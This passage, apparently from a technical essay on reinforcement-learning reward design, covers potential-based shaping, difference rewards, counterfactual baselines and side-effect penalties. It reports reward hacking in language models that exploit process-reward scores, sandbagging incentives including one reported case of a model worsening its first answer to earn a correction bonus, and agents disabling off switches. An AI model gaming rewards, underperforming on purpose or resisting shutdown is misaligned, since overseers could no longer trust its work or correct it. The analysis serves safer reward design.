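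Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation, gives the Bellman equation for the reward $R + F$, with $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ in place of $Q^*(s,a)$. The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one.

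In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the shaped reward and the original are equivalent, so the pair is unhackable.

### The potential at the end of an episode

The cancellation leaves $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$. This term can change which behavior is best if episodes can end in different states. Suppose the robot finishes its day at either of two pumps. Repairing the broken one earns 10, and tinkering with the working one earns nothing. The designer, relying on an old map, has given the broken pump a potential of 5 and the working one a potential of 20. With no discounting, and leaving out the constant for the start state, the robot's total is $10 + 5 = 15$ at the broken pump and $0 + 20 = 20$ at the working one, so it does best by going to the wrong pump.

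Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode prevents this. The last step then cancels whatever bonus the robot has built up, and the comparison returns to 10 against 0. The theorem for the undiscounted case requires every policy to eventually reach a final state that has zero potential and gives no further rewards.

Time limits make this condition easy to miss. If a program stops an episode after 1,000 steps without setting the final potential to zero, the system is rewarded for whatever state it is in at that moment.

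### Bonuses of any other form

Conversely, any bonus that is not a difference of potentials changes the best policy for some combination of environment and base reward.

Without discounting, if a bonus is not a difference of potentials, at least two routes between the same pair of states must earn different totals. Suppose the first earns 3 in bonuses and the second earns 1. We can then build an environment where the system must choose between them and the base reward favours the second by 1. Adding the bonuses puts the first ahead by 1, which changes which route is best.

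The converse is a claim about environments in general. *Inverse RL*, a set of course notes, states that it assumes the freedom to pick any transition probabilities, and *Reward Shaping*, another set of notes, calls it partial for a similar reason. In a corridor of one-way doors, the robot could not step back, so the bonus of 1 for each step forward would do no harm. A potential is safe in every environment, while other bonuses may be safe only in some, so a designer who uses one has to check the environment.

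### What a good potential does

Even when the bonus leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, it helps by giving the system information about the goal earlier in the episode. In the ideal case, the potential of each state is the highest expected return available from there. The expected shaped reward is then zero for a best action and negative for any worse one, so the system can tell good actions from bad ones without looking past the next step.

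Computing this ideal potential would mean solving the task, but a rough estimate can be used instead. A test problem in Klassen's slides uses a grid where a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, and each step gives a reward of -1. The agent should make about 0.8 steps of progress per move, so the estimated potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

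Algorithms such as Q-learning begin with a guess at the value of each action and correct it as rewards arrive. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that starts with the potentials added to its guesses makes the same updates throughout as one that starts without them and receives the bonuses. The potential therefore acts as part of the initial guess, which later experience can correct. A poor potential makes the system waste time exploring in the wrong places, but it doesn't change the best policy.

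### Bonuses for novelty

To give a progress bonus, the designer must know roughly where the goal is. If she does not, she can reward novelty instead, for example by giving the system a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a screen it has not seen before.

No fixed potential over screens can produce this bonus, because the same move from one screen to another earns 1 the first time and 0 the next, while $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ is the same every time. This alone does not rule out applying the theorem, since *Reward Shaping* credits Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending it to potentials that vary over time. Suppose the state includes a record of everything the system has seen, and let the potential be the number of different screens in that record. Without discounting, each new screen raises the potential by 1, so the bonus equals $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$.

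The problem arises at the end of the episode, when a system that has seen 500 screens has a potential of 500 and one that went straight to the goal may have a potential of 40. Setting the final potential to zero would restore the original ranking, but it would also cancel the entire reward for exploring. An ordinary novelty bonus is never cancelled, so it can make exploring worth more than reaching the goal.

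Peter Whidden, a programmer, ran into a version of this problem when he trained an agent to play the game Pokémon Red, as he described in a 2023 video. He rewarded the agent for reaching screens that differed enough from those it had already seen. The agent stayed in one spot near animated flowers and water, because the moving scenery kept producing screens that counted as new. Whidden then required more pixels to change before the agent earned a bonus, and the scenery no longer qualified.

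The higher threshold solves the problem for flowers and water, but the bonus still depends on how much of the picture changed, not on whether the change matters. Two frames of random black-and-white static differ in about half of their pixels, so a television showing static would pass any threshold below that. Raising the threshold can therefore move the agent to a larger distraction. Each increase also removes the bonus for some small changes that are real progress, such as picking up a key, which may change only a few pixels.

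### Scoring the steps of a chain of reasoning

Language models that reason at length before answering have revived interest in progress bonuses. A checker that scores only the final answer gives one reward for thousands of words. To give more frequent feedback, developers train a process reward model, a separate network that scores each step of the reasoning. As with any other reward, the usual method of assigning credit then gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones.

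Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that language models exploit this sum. They trained a process reward model on human judgements of whether individual steps were correct, then used it to train language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. For example, in one response from these training runs, the model spends the first three steps thinking about the problem and the next six working out a solution that contains errors.

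| Step | Content | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | Solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | Solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | Solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | Solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | Solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
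| 9 | Solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Under the sum, every thinking step gets positive credit and every solution step gets negative credit, including step 4, which scored 0.90. Training therefore makes the model more likely to think and less likely to attempt a solution. Models trained this way learned to produce only the thinking. The scores are not differences of a potential, so they don't cancel when added up, and the model can raise a response's total by adding more high-scoring steps.

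Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum, so a response is worth only as much as its worst step, and extra good steps no longer add anything. Here the worst step is step 7. Every step up to that point gets the same credit of −0.70, and the steps after it get none. Their experiments used a smooth approximation of this rule.

The comparison used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, which averaged 39.5% across five benchmarks before training. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had fallen to around 30%. With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps, and the best saved version averaged 49.3%. Training only on checks of the final answer gave 48.3%.

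Taking the minimum step score delayed the exploitation but did not end it. At around step 270, the step scores rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned to reply with phrases such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. The process reward model gave these responses high scores because it scores each step using only the text up to that point. This happened in every run that relied on the process reward model alone. When the researchers added answer checks for a tenth of the problems, training remained stable and the average reached 53.3%. Taking the minimum had fixed how the rule combined the step scores, but the scores were still a flawed proxy, and only the added information about correctness helped with that.

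### Potentials for reasoning models

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, apply potentials to the same problem. They split a chain of reasoning into segments. At the end of each segment, they make the model stop and answer several times, and the share of correct answers is the potential. A segment that raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5 gets a bonus of about 0.3, and a segment that lowers it gets a penalty.

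Ai and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT). As they write its formula, the bonus for a segment is the final result, 1 or 0, minus the chance of success when the segment began. Suppose a model ends with a correct answer after three segments that began with chances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The bonuses are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which total 1.2. If the model had spoiled its own work, so that the chances were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and then recovered, the total would have been 2.3. They call this a risk of sandbagging, meaning that the model could get a larger bonus by making things worse and then fixing them.

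The totals are right, but the model may not learn from them. The formula credits each segment only with its own bonus, and the chance of success at the start of a segment is fixed before the model writes it. Subtracting that chance therefore only reduces noise, as the baseline does in the pump example. The model would have an incentive to sandbag if earlier segments also got credit for later bonuses. The paper's evidence is a graph of how often a segment lowered the chance of success. That rate was erratic under MRT, with spikes late in training, and fell steadily under SHAPE. Either deliberate detours or unstable training would produce such spikes.

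SHAPE deliberately departs from the theorem. Its discount factor falls as a segment gets longer, to a minimum of 0.9, because the researchers want shorter reasoning and the original reward doesn't encourage it. For a long segment that raises the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.85, the bonus is $0.9 \times 0.85 - 0.8 = -0.035$, so the model loses reward for a useful segment. The same gain from 0.1 to 0.15 earns $0.9 \times 0.15 - 0.1 = 0.035$, so the rule mostly discourages long refinements of work that is already nearly right.

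Such a bonus no longer cancels, so the researchers prove a weaker guarantee, that any correct response earns more in total than any wrong one if the weight on the bonus is below 0.5. They used a weight of 0.3. Across three models, accuracy on mathematics problems rose by about 3 percentage points compared with rewarding only the final answer, and responses were about 30% shorter. But when they lowered the minimum discount to 0.7, performance collapsed because the model cut its reasoning short to avoid the penalty. The guarantee covers only how responses are rewarded, so a model pushed to be brief may still fail to find correct ones.

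The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. The summed step scores and the length penalty are consistent with this warning. A bonus based on a true potential is an exception because, with the right discount and the right value at the end, it cannot make a worse policy outrank a better one.

### Flaws in the base reward

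Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the base reward, even if that policy is to pump water in a circle past the gauge. A bonus for getting near the pump would only help the robot discover the trick sooner. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) combined potential-based shaping with a flawed dirt sensor in a small simulated cleaning task. The trained agent scored 23 on the sensor's reward and 0 on the true one.

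The theorem also doesn't determine which policy a system will reach in limited training. Two potentials that preserve the ranking of policies can steer early exploration differently, and the models that Çağatan and Zhao trained locked into the first strategy that earned reward. A potential can therefore decide whether a system discovers an exploit or the intended solution first, even though it doesn't change how much either is worth.

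## Paying for improvement over what would have happened

A shaping bonus compares the state after an action with the state before it. An improvement rule, such as $D - B$ for the pump, compares the actual result with the result that other behaviour would have produced. Improvement rules are especially useful for teams, because when ten systems share one result, that result alone does not show whether any particular system helped.

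### The difference reward

The computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a reward for this situation in the late 1990s. Write $W(a_i, a_{-i})$ for the team's result when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and the others take actions $a_{-i}$. The difference reward subtracts the result the team would have had if agent $i$ had taken a fixed default action $c_i$, such as doing nothing:

$$\Delta_i = W(a_i, a_{-i}) - W(c_i, a_{-i})$$

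They called their version the wonderful life utility, after the film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never been born.

For a single decision the rule is safe, because the subtracted term does not contain $a_i$. If the agent switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$, that term stays the same and cancels:

$$\Delta_i' - \Delta_i = W(a_i', a_{-i}) - W(a_i, a_{-i})$$

If the agent raises its reward by switching moves, it therefore raises the team's result by the same amount. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls a reward factored if it is aligned with the team's result in this way. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states the general condition that the subtracted term may be anything that does not depend on the agent's own move.

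Suppose two systems look after a water supply. Mending a leak takes only one system and saves 30 litres. Cleaning a filter adds 20. If both go to the leak, the team gains 30 litres, but each system's difference reward is 0 because the other would have mended the leak without it. If one switches to the filter, its reward rises to 20 and the team's gain rises to 50.

Rewarding each agent with the whole team result would also be aligned, but the difference reward cancels much of the variation caused by other agents, so each agent can learn faster. It may also need less information. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out that rewarding every router in a large network with the team result means sending each one the throughput of the entire network at every step.

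The guarantee applies when one agent changes its behavior and the others don't. If lifting a pump cover takes two systems, neither gains by trying alone, so both may leave it in place.

### The sabotaged pump

Now suppose a single system makes two decisions a day. In the morning it can leave the pump alone or loosen a valve, and in the afternoon it services the pump. The rule computes the default in the afternoon. The default is the amount the pump would deliver if the system did nothing from then on.

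A system that leaves the valve alone earns $100 - 60 = 40$. If the system loosens the valve, the pump would deliver only 10 litres without service instead of 60, and it delivers 90 after service instead of 100. The system then earns $90 - 10 = 80$, which is twice as much, even though the pump delivers less water.

| Behaviour | Litres delivered | Default computed in the afternoon | Reward with that default | Reward with the default fixed at 60 |
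|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service only | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Loosen the valve, then service | 90 | 10 | 80 | 30 |

The safety argument fails here because the default replaces only the afternoon's action. The loosened valve is part of the situation in both terms, and it lowers the subtracted term by 50 litres but the delivery by only 10. If a rule pays a difference reward at every step, the expected return is

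$$J_\Delta(\pi) = J_R(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, c)\Big]$$

The default action $c$ is fixed, but the states $s_t$ depend on what the system did earlier. The system can therefore raise its return by reaching states in which doing nothing would go badly. This can happen without any plan to cheat. For example, a system that skips routine upkeep earns more reward for later repairs, and training could strengthen the neglect along with the repairs.

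Wolpert and Tumer's theory includes a condition that rules this out. An agent's effect set contains everything that its state at a given moment influences, including other agents' later actions. Their guarantee applies when the hypothetical holds this whole set at a fixed value. For the pump, the default would then also have to undo the morning's action, which brings it back to 60. A rule that replaces only the current action uses the same formula but doesn't meet this condition.

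### Baselines inside the training update

Many training algorithms also subtract a baseline, but they do it in the update for each action and leave the reward for the episode unchanged. If we subtract from the return in REINFORCE a number $b(s)$ that depends on the state but not on the action, the average effect on the update is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s) = b(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

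The action probabilities always add up to 1, so subtracting the same amount from every action's reward does not change the average update. The subtraction can make individual updates less noisy, but it does not change which behaviour training favours.

Counterfactual Multi-Agent policy gradients (COMA), a method for training teams, uses a baseline of this kind. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, give its formula for the credit that agent $i$ receives:

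$$A^i(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \sum_{b} \pi^i(b \mid s)\, Q(s, \langle a_{-i}, b\rangle)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is a learned estimate of the return after the team takes the joint action $a$ in state $s$. The sum averages $Q$ over the actions agent $i$ might have taken, weighted by its policy, with the other agents' actions held fixed.

This is safe for the pump. Suppose the system loosens the valve on half the mornings and always services the pump in the afternoon. With no discounting, the return is 90 after a loosened valve and 100 otherwise, so the average is 95. Loosening the valve therefore gets a credit of −5, and leaving it alone gets +5. The afternoon's baseline, however low, affects only the update for the afternoon's action, so it never rewards the morning's sabotage.

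Castellini and colleagues wanted to avoid learning $Q$, which is hard with many agents. Their method computes a difference from the immediate reward at each step, then adds up the differences over the rest of the episode. They subtract the reward averaged over the agent's own policy, rather than the reward for a fixed default action. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls this the aristocrat utility, because it compares the agent's actual action with its average one.

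Their 2020 preprint claims that the summed differences amount to subtracting an action-independent baseline, so the expected gradient stays the same. The proof holds for the current step, but the sum also includes later states, which the current action can change. Each later difference compares an action drawn from the policy with the policy's own average in the same state, so it averages zero in every state. On average, then, what happens in the afternoon doesn't affect the update for the morning's action. Loosening the valve earns no extra reward, but neither does maintenance that brings benefits later. The method outperformed COMA in the preprint's experiments, which is possible if the best immediate action is usually also best in the long run.

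### Credit for language models that work together

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply the difference reward to pairs of language models. One model, the Thinker, writes reasoning, and another, the Solver, reads it and gives the final answer. To compute the Thinker's credit, they also have the Solver answer alone. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0 for making no difference and −1 for turning a right answer into a wrong one. The Solver needs a different rule because without the Solver there is no final answer.

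They prove that this subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the solo answer does not depend on what the Thinker wrote. The condition holds here because the Solver answers alone without seeing the Thinker's text. They also argue that the rule discourages free-riding. The theorem limits how far this can go, because a rule with the same expected gradient has the same incentives. What it removes is the accidental reinforcement that a useless Thinker gets whenever the Solver happens to succeed. (In practice they also rescale the credit, and the theorem doesn't cover that step.)

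The results were mixed, as one might expect from a change that mainly affects noise. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, counterfactual credit beat a shared reward by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models in the main comparison. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, it raised one model's accuracy from 42.5% to 52.5% but lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. Counterfactual credit requires extra checks of answers, so the two rules did not use equal computing power.

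*COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that writes a plan for a team of agents. The plan sets each agent's duty, the size of model it uses and whose output it reads. Training changes one field of the plan, for example by replacing a specialised duty with a generic one, and runs both versions. The update then favours whichever version of the field earned more reward. It applies only to the words in that field, so the comparison gives other parts of the plan no direct credit for making the team depend on the field.

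### Three rewards for an adviser

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, compared rewards with and without a baseline. They trained a small language model to advise another model partway through a task, and kept the model receiving the advice frozen. They tried three ways to score a piece of advice:

- **Outcome.** The score is 1 if the advised model completes the task and 0 if it fails. Training compares this with the average for other advice given at the same point.
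- **Improvement over no advice.** Training subtracts the success rate of several runs from the same point without advice.
- **Paired runs.** The score is the result with advice minus the result of one run without it, where both runs use the same random numbers.

The third method aims to cancel luck, but the advice lengthens the text and the two runs soon diverge. The same random number may then affect unrelated decisions. Polezhaev and colleagues did not measure how much luck the method still cancelled.

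The two baseline methods improved faster at first, but the one that subtracted the average without advice later fell behind. These curves came from only 20 validation tasks and had no confidence bands, so they don't establish a ranking. The researchers kept the plain outcome reward, which needs no extra runs. With that reward, success on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, rose from 21.6% without advice to 46.9%.

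They suggest a reason for the later decline. Suppose the model succeeds 20% of the time without advice, and two pieces of advice raise this to 40% and 60%. Compared with no advice, both get positive credit, 20 and 40 points. Compared with their own average, they get −10 and +10. The gap is 20 points either way, and with exact gradients the choice of baseline would make no difference on average. But practical algorithms clip large updates, which can make the sign of the credit matter.

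### Paying for the gap between two learners

Some rules pay for regret, a learner's shortfall from the best possible policy. Nobody usually knows the best policy, so Dennis and colleagues used a second learner in its place. Their method, PAIRED, introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), trains three systems. A generator creates practice environments, the protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train, and the antagonist stands in for the best policy. The estimated regret is

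$$\text{regret} \approx R^{A} - R^{P}$$

where $R^A$ is the antagonist's return and $R^P$ the protagonist's. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this gap, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

Rewarding the generator only for the protagonist's failures would encourage it to create impossible environments. Under the regret rule, the generator gets no reward for an environment in which both agents fail. The 2020 paper proves that if none of the three can gain by changing its own policy alone, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, because otherwise it could reduce the gap to zero by copying the antagonist. But a weak antagonist makes this a weak guarantee. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) notes that if the antagonist stops improving, the generator can no longer push the protagonist to improve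 further.

The generator can also widen the gap by treating the two agents differently. Dharna and colleagues report that when the PAIRED researchers tried the method on a simulated robot, the generator changed a joint's resistance while the robot was moving, instead of fixing the environment beforehand. It appeared to apply noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and make the task easier for the antagonist, and training failed.

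The researchers never fully established how the generator distinguished the two agents. The agents may have moved differently, so that the robot's current state revealed which one was in control. If so, a protagonist that copied the antagonist exactly would have faced the same forces, and the theorem could still hold at equilibrium. But training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Fixing the forces before either agent acts would prevent the generator from favouring one of them in this way.

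Even an exact measure of regret can be a bad thing to maximise. *ROTATE* (2025) gives a small game in which two players share a payoff. The partner chooses A or B, and the teammate chooses X or Y.

| Partner's choice | Payoff if teammate chooses X | Payoff if teammate chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 |

If the teammate chooses X, the partner can't make a mistake, so regret is zero. If the teammate chooses Y, the best reply earns 1, and a partner that chooses A with probability $p$ has expected regret $1 - p$. A teammate that earns reward for the partner's regret will therefore choose Y unless the partner always chooses A. The players then share at most 1 when they could have shared 5. The estimate of regret is accurate, but the teammate's choice determines both the best reward available and the reward earned.

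### Paying for changed answers

*Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model, the Proposer, writes a hypothetical variation on a case. Another, the Solver, reads it and reconsiders its answer to the original case. In an early attempt, the Proposer earned a reward whenever the Solver changed its answer, regardless of the direction of the change.

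For a yes-or-no question, this reward is the change in correctness without its sign.

| Solver's answer before and after | Reward for a changed answer | Improvement in correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | +1 |
| Right, then wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Right both times | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong both times | 0 | 0 |

Two of the pilot cases involved hospital patients who survived, and the Proposer's change would have earned the reward in both. In one, the Proposer raised the patient's diastolic blood pressure from 52 to 70 in the hypothetical, and the Solver cut its estimated probability of death from 0.637 to 0.148, which corrected a wrong prediction. In the other, the Proposer raised the blood pressure from 49 to 60, and the estimate rose from 0.029 to 0.593, which made a correct prediction wrong.

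Han and colleagues report that corrections and harmful reversals cancelled each other out in the early attempt. The two cases show how this can happen, but not how often it did, and the final accuracy would not show that either. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the Solver may have corrected 10% of the answers and spoiled none, or corrected 30% and spoiled 20%.

The replacement reward gives positive credit for a right answer after reconsideration, whether the Solver corrected itself or kept an already correct answer. A wrong answer always receives a negative total. The reward also includes an improvement term, which is the change in the Solver's log-probability for the true answer, limited to the range −2 to 2. The Proposer cannot inflate this term by making the Solver's original answer worse, because the Solver is frozen and gives that answer before seeing the Proposer's text.

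### Bonuses for self-correction

The risk is greater when the same model produces both answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models to attempt each problem twice, without telling them whether the first attempt was right. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of mathematics problems on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second. On the second attempt, it changed 4.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong.

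Rewarding only correct answers tended to produce a good first attempt followed by little or no revision. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, therefore adds a bonus for improvement between the first attempt and the second. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) gives this bonus as $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$ with $\alpha = 10$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores for the first and second attempts, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

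If we add this bonus to the ordinary rewards for the two attempts, a model that is right both times earns $1 + 1 + 0 = 2$, while a model that fails and then succeeds earns $0 + 1 + 10 = 11$. A model could therefore learn to get the first attempt wrong on purpose.

Whether training encourages a deliberate mistake on the first attempt depends on which attempt gets credit for the bonus. Kumar and colleagues list a discount factor of 0. If that applies between the attempts, the first one is credited only with $r_1$, so a deliberate mistake loses reward. The second attempt's reward is $r_2 + 10(r_2 - r_1) = 11r_2 - 10r_1$. Since $r_1$ is fixed by then, the bonus gives the second answer eleven times the weight and subtracts a constant. Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning avoids an incentive to sandbag in the same way.

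Kumar and colleagues documented a failure to revise. Their main result for mathematics is a gain of 15.6 percentage points in the difference between the two attempts. Worse first attempts could also widen that difference, so this result alone does not rule them out. Abbasloo and Cheng provide more direct evidence in their comparison of training methods. Their model trained with SCoRe gave more correct first answers than the untrained model on SuperGPQA, a broad test of knowledge.

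However, Abbasloo and Cheng also mention in an appendix that they had observed a model degrading its first answer to earn a reward for correcting it. First answers did not get worse in the training runs they compared in the paper. So the feared behaviour has occurred in at least one project, but this is not evidence that it is common or that SCoRe causes it. A model that abandons a right answer and then returns to it is not necessarily gaming a bonus, because they found that training for accuracy alone also made this pattern more common.

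Their own rule gives the model less reason to fail on purpose. The model answers, writes an objection to its answer, judges the objection and then answers again. A correct first answer earns 1 and a correct final answer earns another 1, which doubles to 2 if both the first answer and the objection were wrong. The model therefore earns 2 if both answers are right, and also if it starts with a wrong answer, writes a wrong objection and then answers correctly. Judging the objection correctly adds 0.4 in either case. A deliberate mistake gains nothing as long as the model reliably keeps its right answers, but a model that easily abandons them could still earn more by starting with a wrong one.

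### Fixing the baseline beforehand

If someone records the pump's default of 60 litres before the system acts, loosening the valve earns 30 and honest service earns 40. The baseline is again outside the system's control, so the rule ranks policies in the same order as the delivery rule.

The first training stage of SCoRe applies a looser version of this idea by training the model to improve its second attempt while keeping its first attempts close to the original model's. Han and Polezhaev each use frozen models, which also keep the comparison out of the learner's control.

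A fixed baseline can go out of date, though. Suppose a drought reduces delivery to 70 litres with service and 30 without it. Service still adds 40 litres, but a baseline of 60 gives a reward of only 10. The system has no new reason to sabotage the pump, but the reward varies with the weather again. A better baseline might be the output of similar pumps nearby that nobody services. They would share the drought, and the comparison would be safe as long as the system could not affect them.

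In a simulator, the designer can instead rerun the episode from the start under the default policy. This keeps the weather the same but removes the effects of the system's own earlier actions. Outside a simulator, the designer needs a model of the pump to calculate the result. Side-effect penalties that compare the world with what would have happened if the system had done nothing also depend on when the inaction is assumed to begin.

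The baseline must also be recorded before the system can influence it. Suppose the baseline is fixed for each year at the pump's average daily output during the previous December, when the system is already running the pump. If the system cuts output by 20 litres a day that December, it loses 620 litres' worth of reward that month. But the cut also lowers the next year's baseline by 20 litres a day, which earns the system an extra 7,300 litres' worth of reward over that year.

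## Penalising side effects by comparison with doing nothing

An improvement rule uses a hypothetical result to measure how much good the system has done. A hypothetical result can also help measure how much the system has disturbed. Suppose the pump robot tramples a vegetable garden on its way to the pump. It still receives full reward under the delivery rule, because nobody thought to include gardens. The designer could add a penalty for damaging gardens, then one for fences and one for beehives, but the list would never be complete. An impact penalty avoids the need for a list by penalising any difference between the actual state of the world and a hypothetical one.

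Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from it, and $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given distance. The penalty applies to intended changes as well, so the system should make a change only if the task reward makes up for the penalty. An agent crossing a room might save a second by knocking over a vase, but a moderate penalty makes it worth going around. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, but the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty. A ban on all irreversible changes would protect the vase but also prevent the agent from making the omelette.

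### Three baselines

Researchers have mainly used three baseline states:

- **Starting state.** The world as it was when the system began.
- **Inaction.** The world as it would be now if the system had never acted.
- **Stepwise inaction.** The world as it would be now if the system had stayed idle for the latest step only.

Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines using two conveyor belts in small grid worlds. One belt is in a sushi restaurant and carries a dish to a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent must reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt. Under the starting-state baseline, an eaten dish counts as a change, so the agent can lower its penalty through interference, by pushing the dish off before the customer gets it. The other two baselines give the agent no reason to interfere, because the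 customer would have eaten the dish if the agent had done nothing.

The other belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the inaction baseline penalises the agent for the intact vase for the rest of the episode. The agent can collect the reward and then stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is known as offsetting. The stepwise baseline penalises the rescue only once, so putting the vase back would not reduce the penalty.

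### The vase in numbers

Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and a vase breaks at step 5 if the agent leaves it alone. Lifting the vase off earns 50 immediately. If the agent then puts it back, the vase breaks at step 8. For the starting-state and inaction baselines, the penalty is 2 for each step on which the vase is whole in either the current state or the baseline state and broken in the other.

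The stepwise baseline also needs an inaction rollout, which runs both states forward with the agent idle before comparing them. Comparing them immediately would show no damage, because neither lifting the vase nor putting it back breaks anything within that step. The penalty is 2 if the vase breaks in only one of the two rollouts.

| Behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
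| Leave the vase alone | 0 − 32 = −32 | 0 | 0 |
| Lift it off and leave it off | 50 | 50 − 32 = 18 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Lift it off, then put it back | 50 − 26 = 24 | 50 − 6 = 44 | 50 − 4 = 46 |

Under the inaction baseline, keeping the vase whole incurs a penalty of 2 on each of the 16 steps from step 5 onwards. Putting the vase back limits the penalty to three steps, so breaking it is the better choice. Under the stepwise baseline, putting it back adds another penalty of 2, because that action changes the vase's future again.

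The starting-state baseline handles this case well only because the vase starts out whole. It gives the agent a penalty of 32 for leaving the vase alone, and the same kind of penalty leads the agent to take the customer's food.

### Measuring the distance

One simple measure of distance is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Let $R(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It is 1 if the agent is already in $y$, 0 if it can never get there, and otherwise lower the more steps it takes. The unreachability penalty is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$. Any irreversible change raises the penalty to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no extra penalty for breaking a hundred more.

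Relative reachability considers every state the agent might want to reach and averages the losses:

$$d_{\text{RR}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; x) - R(s_t; x)\big)$$

where the sum runs over all $N$ states $x$. Suppose there are 20 states, all within reach from the baseline. One irreversible action leaves 18 of them within reach, and another leaves only 10. If we ignore travel time, relative reachability charges 0.1 for the first action and 0.5 for the second. If both actions put the baseline itself out of reach, unreachability charges 1 for each.

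Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a box that blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it aside, where the agent can still move it. Both pushes are irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the original arrangement. With all three baselines, the unreachability penalty failed this test and relative reachability passed.

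Attainable utility preservation (AUP) asks what the agent could still achieve, instead of which states it could still reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, begin with $n$ auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the highest expected return available under the $i$-th of them after action $a$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. In a later version of the formula, the agent receives

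$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price. Breaking a vase lowers the return available under every reward function that involves the vase. The designer doesn't know the correct reward function, but an action that makes many random goals harder to achieve will often make the correct one harder too. In the 2019 experiments, five random functions were enough.

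The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If the designers are about to turn the agent off, disabling the switch raises every $Q_i$ compared with doing nothing, because the agent can achieve nothing once it is off. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage desirable changes.

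### Results in grid worlds

Turner and colleagues ran five tests. With every penalty in the table below, the agent kept the box out of the corner and avoided bumping into a person. Results differed between penalties on the other three.

| Penalty | Leaves the off switch alone | Keeps the rescued vase | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
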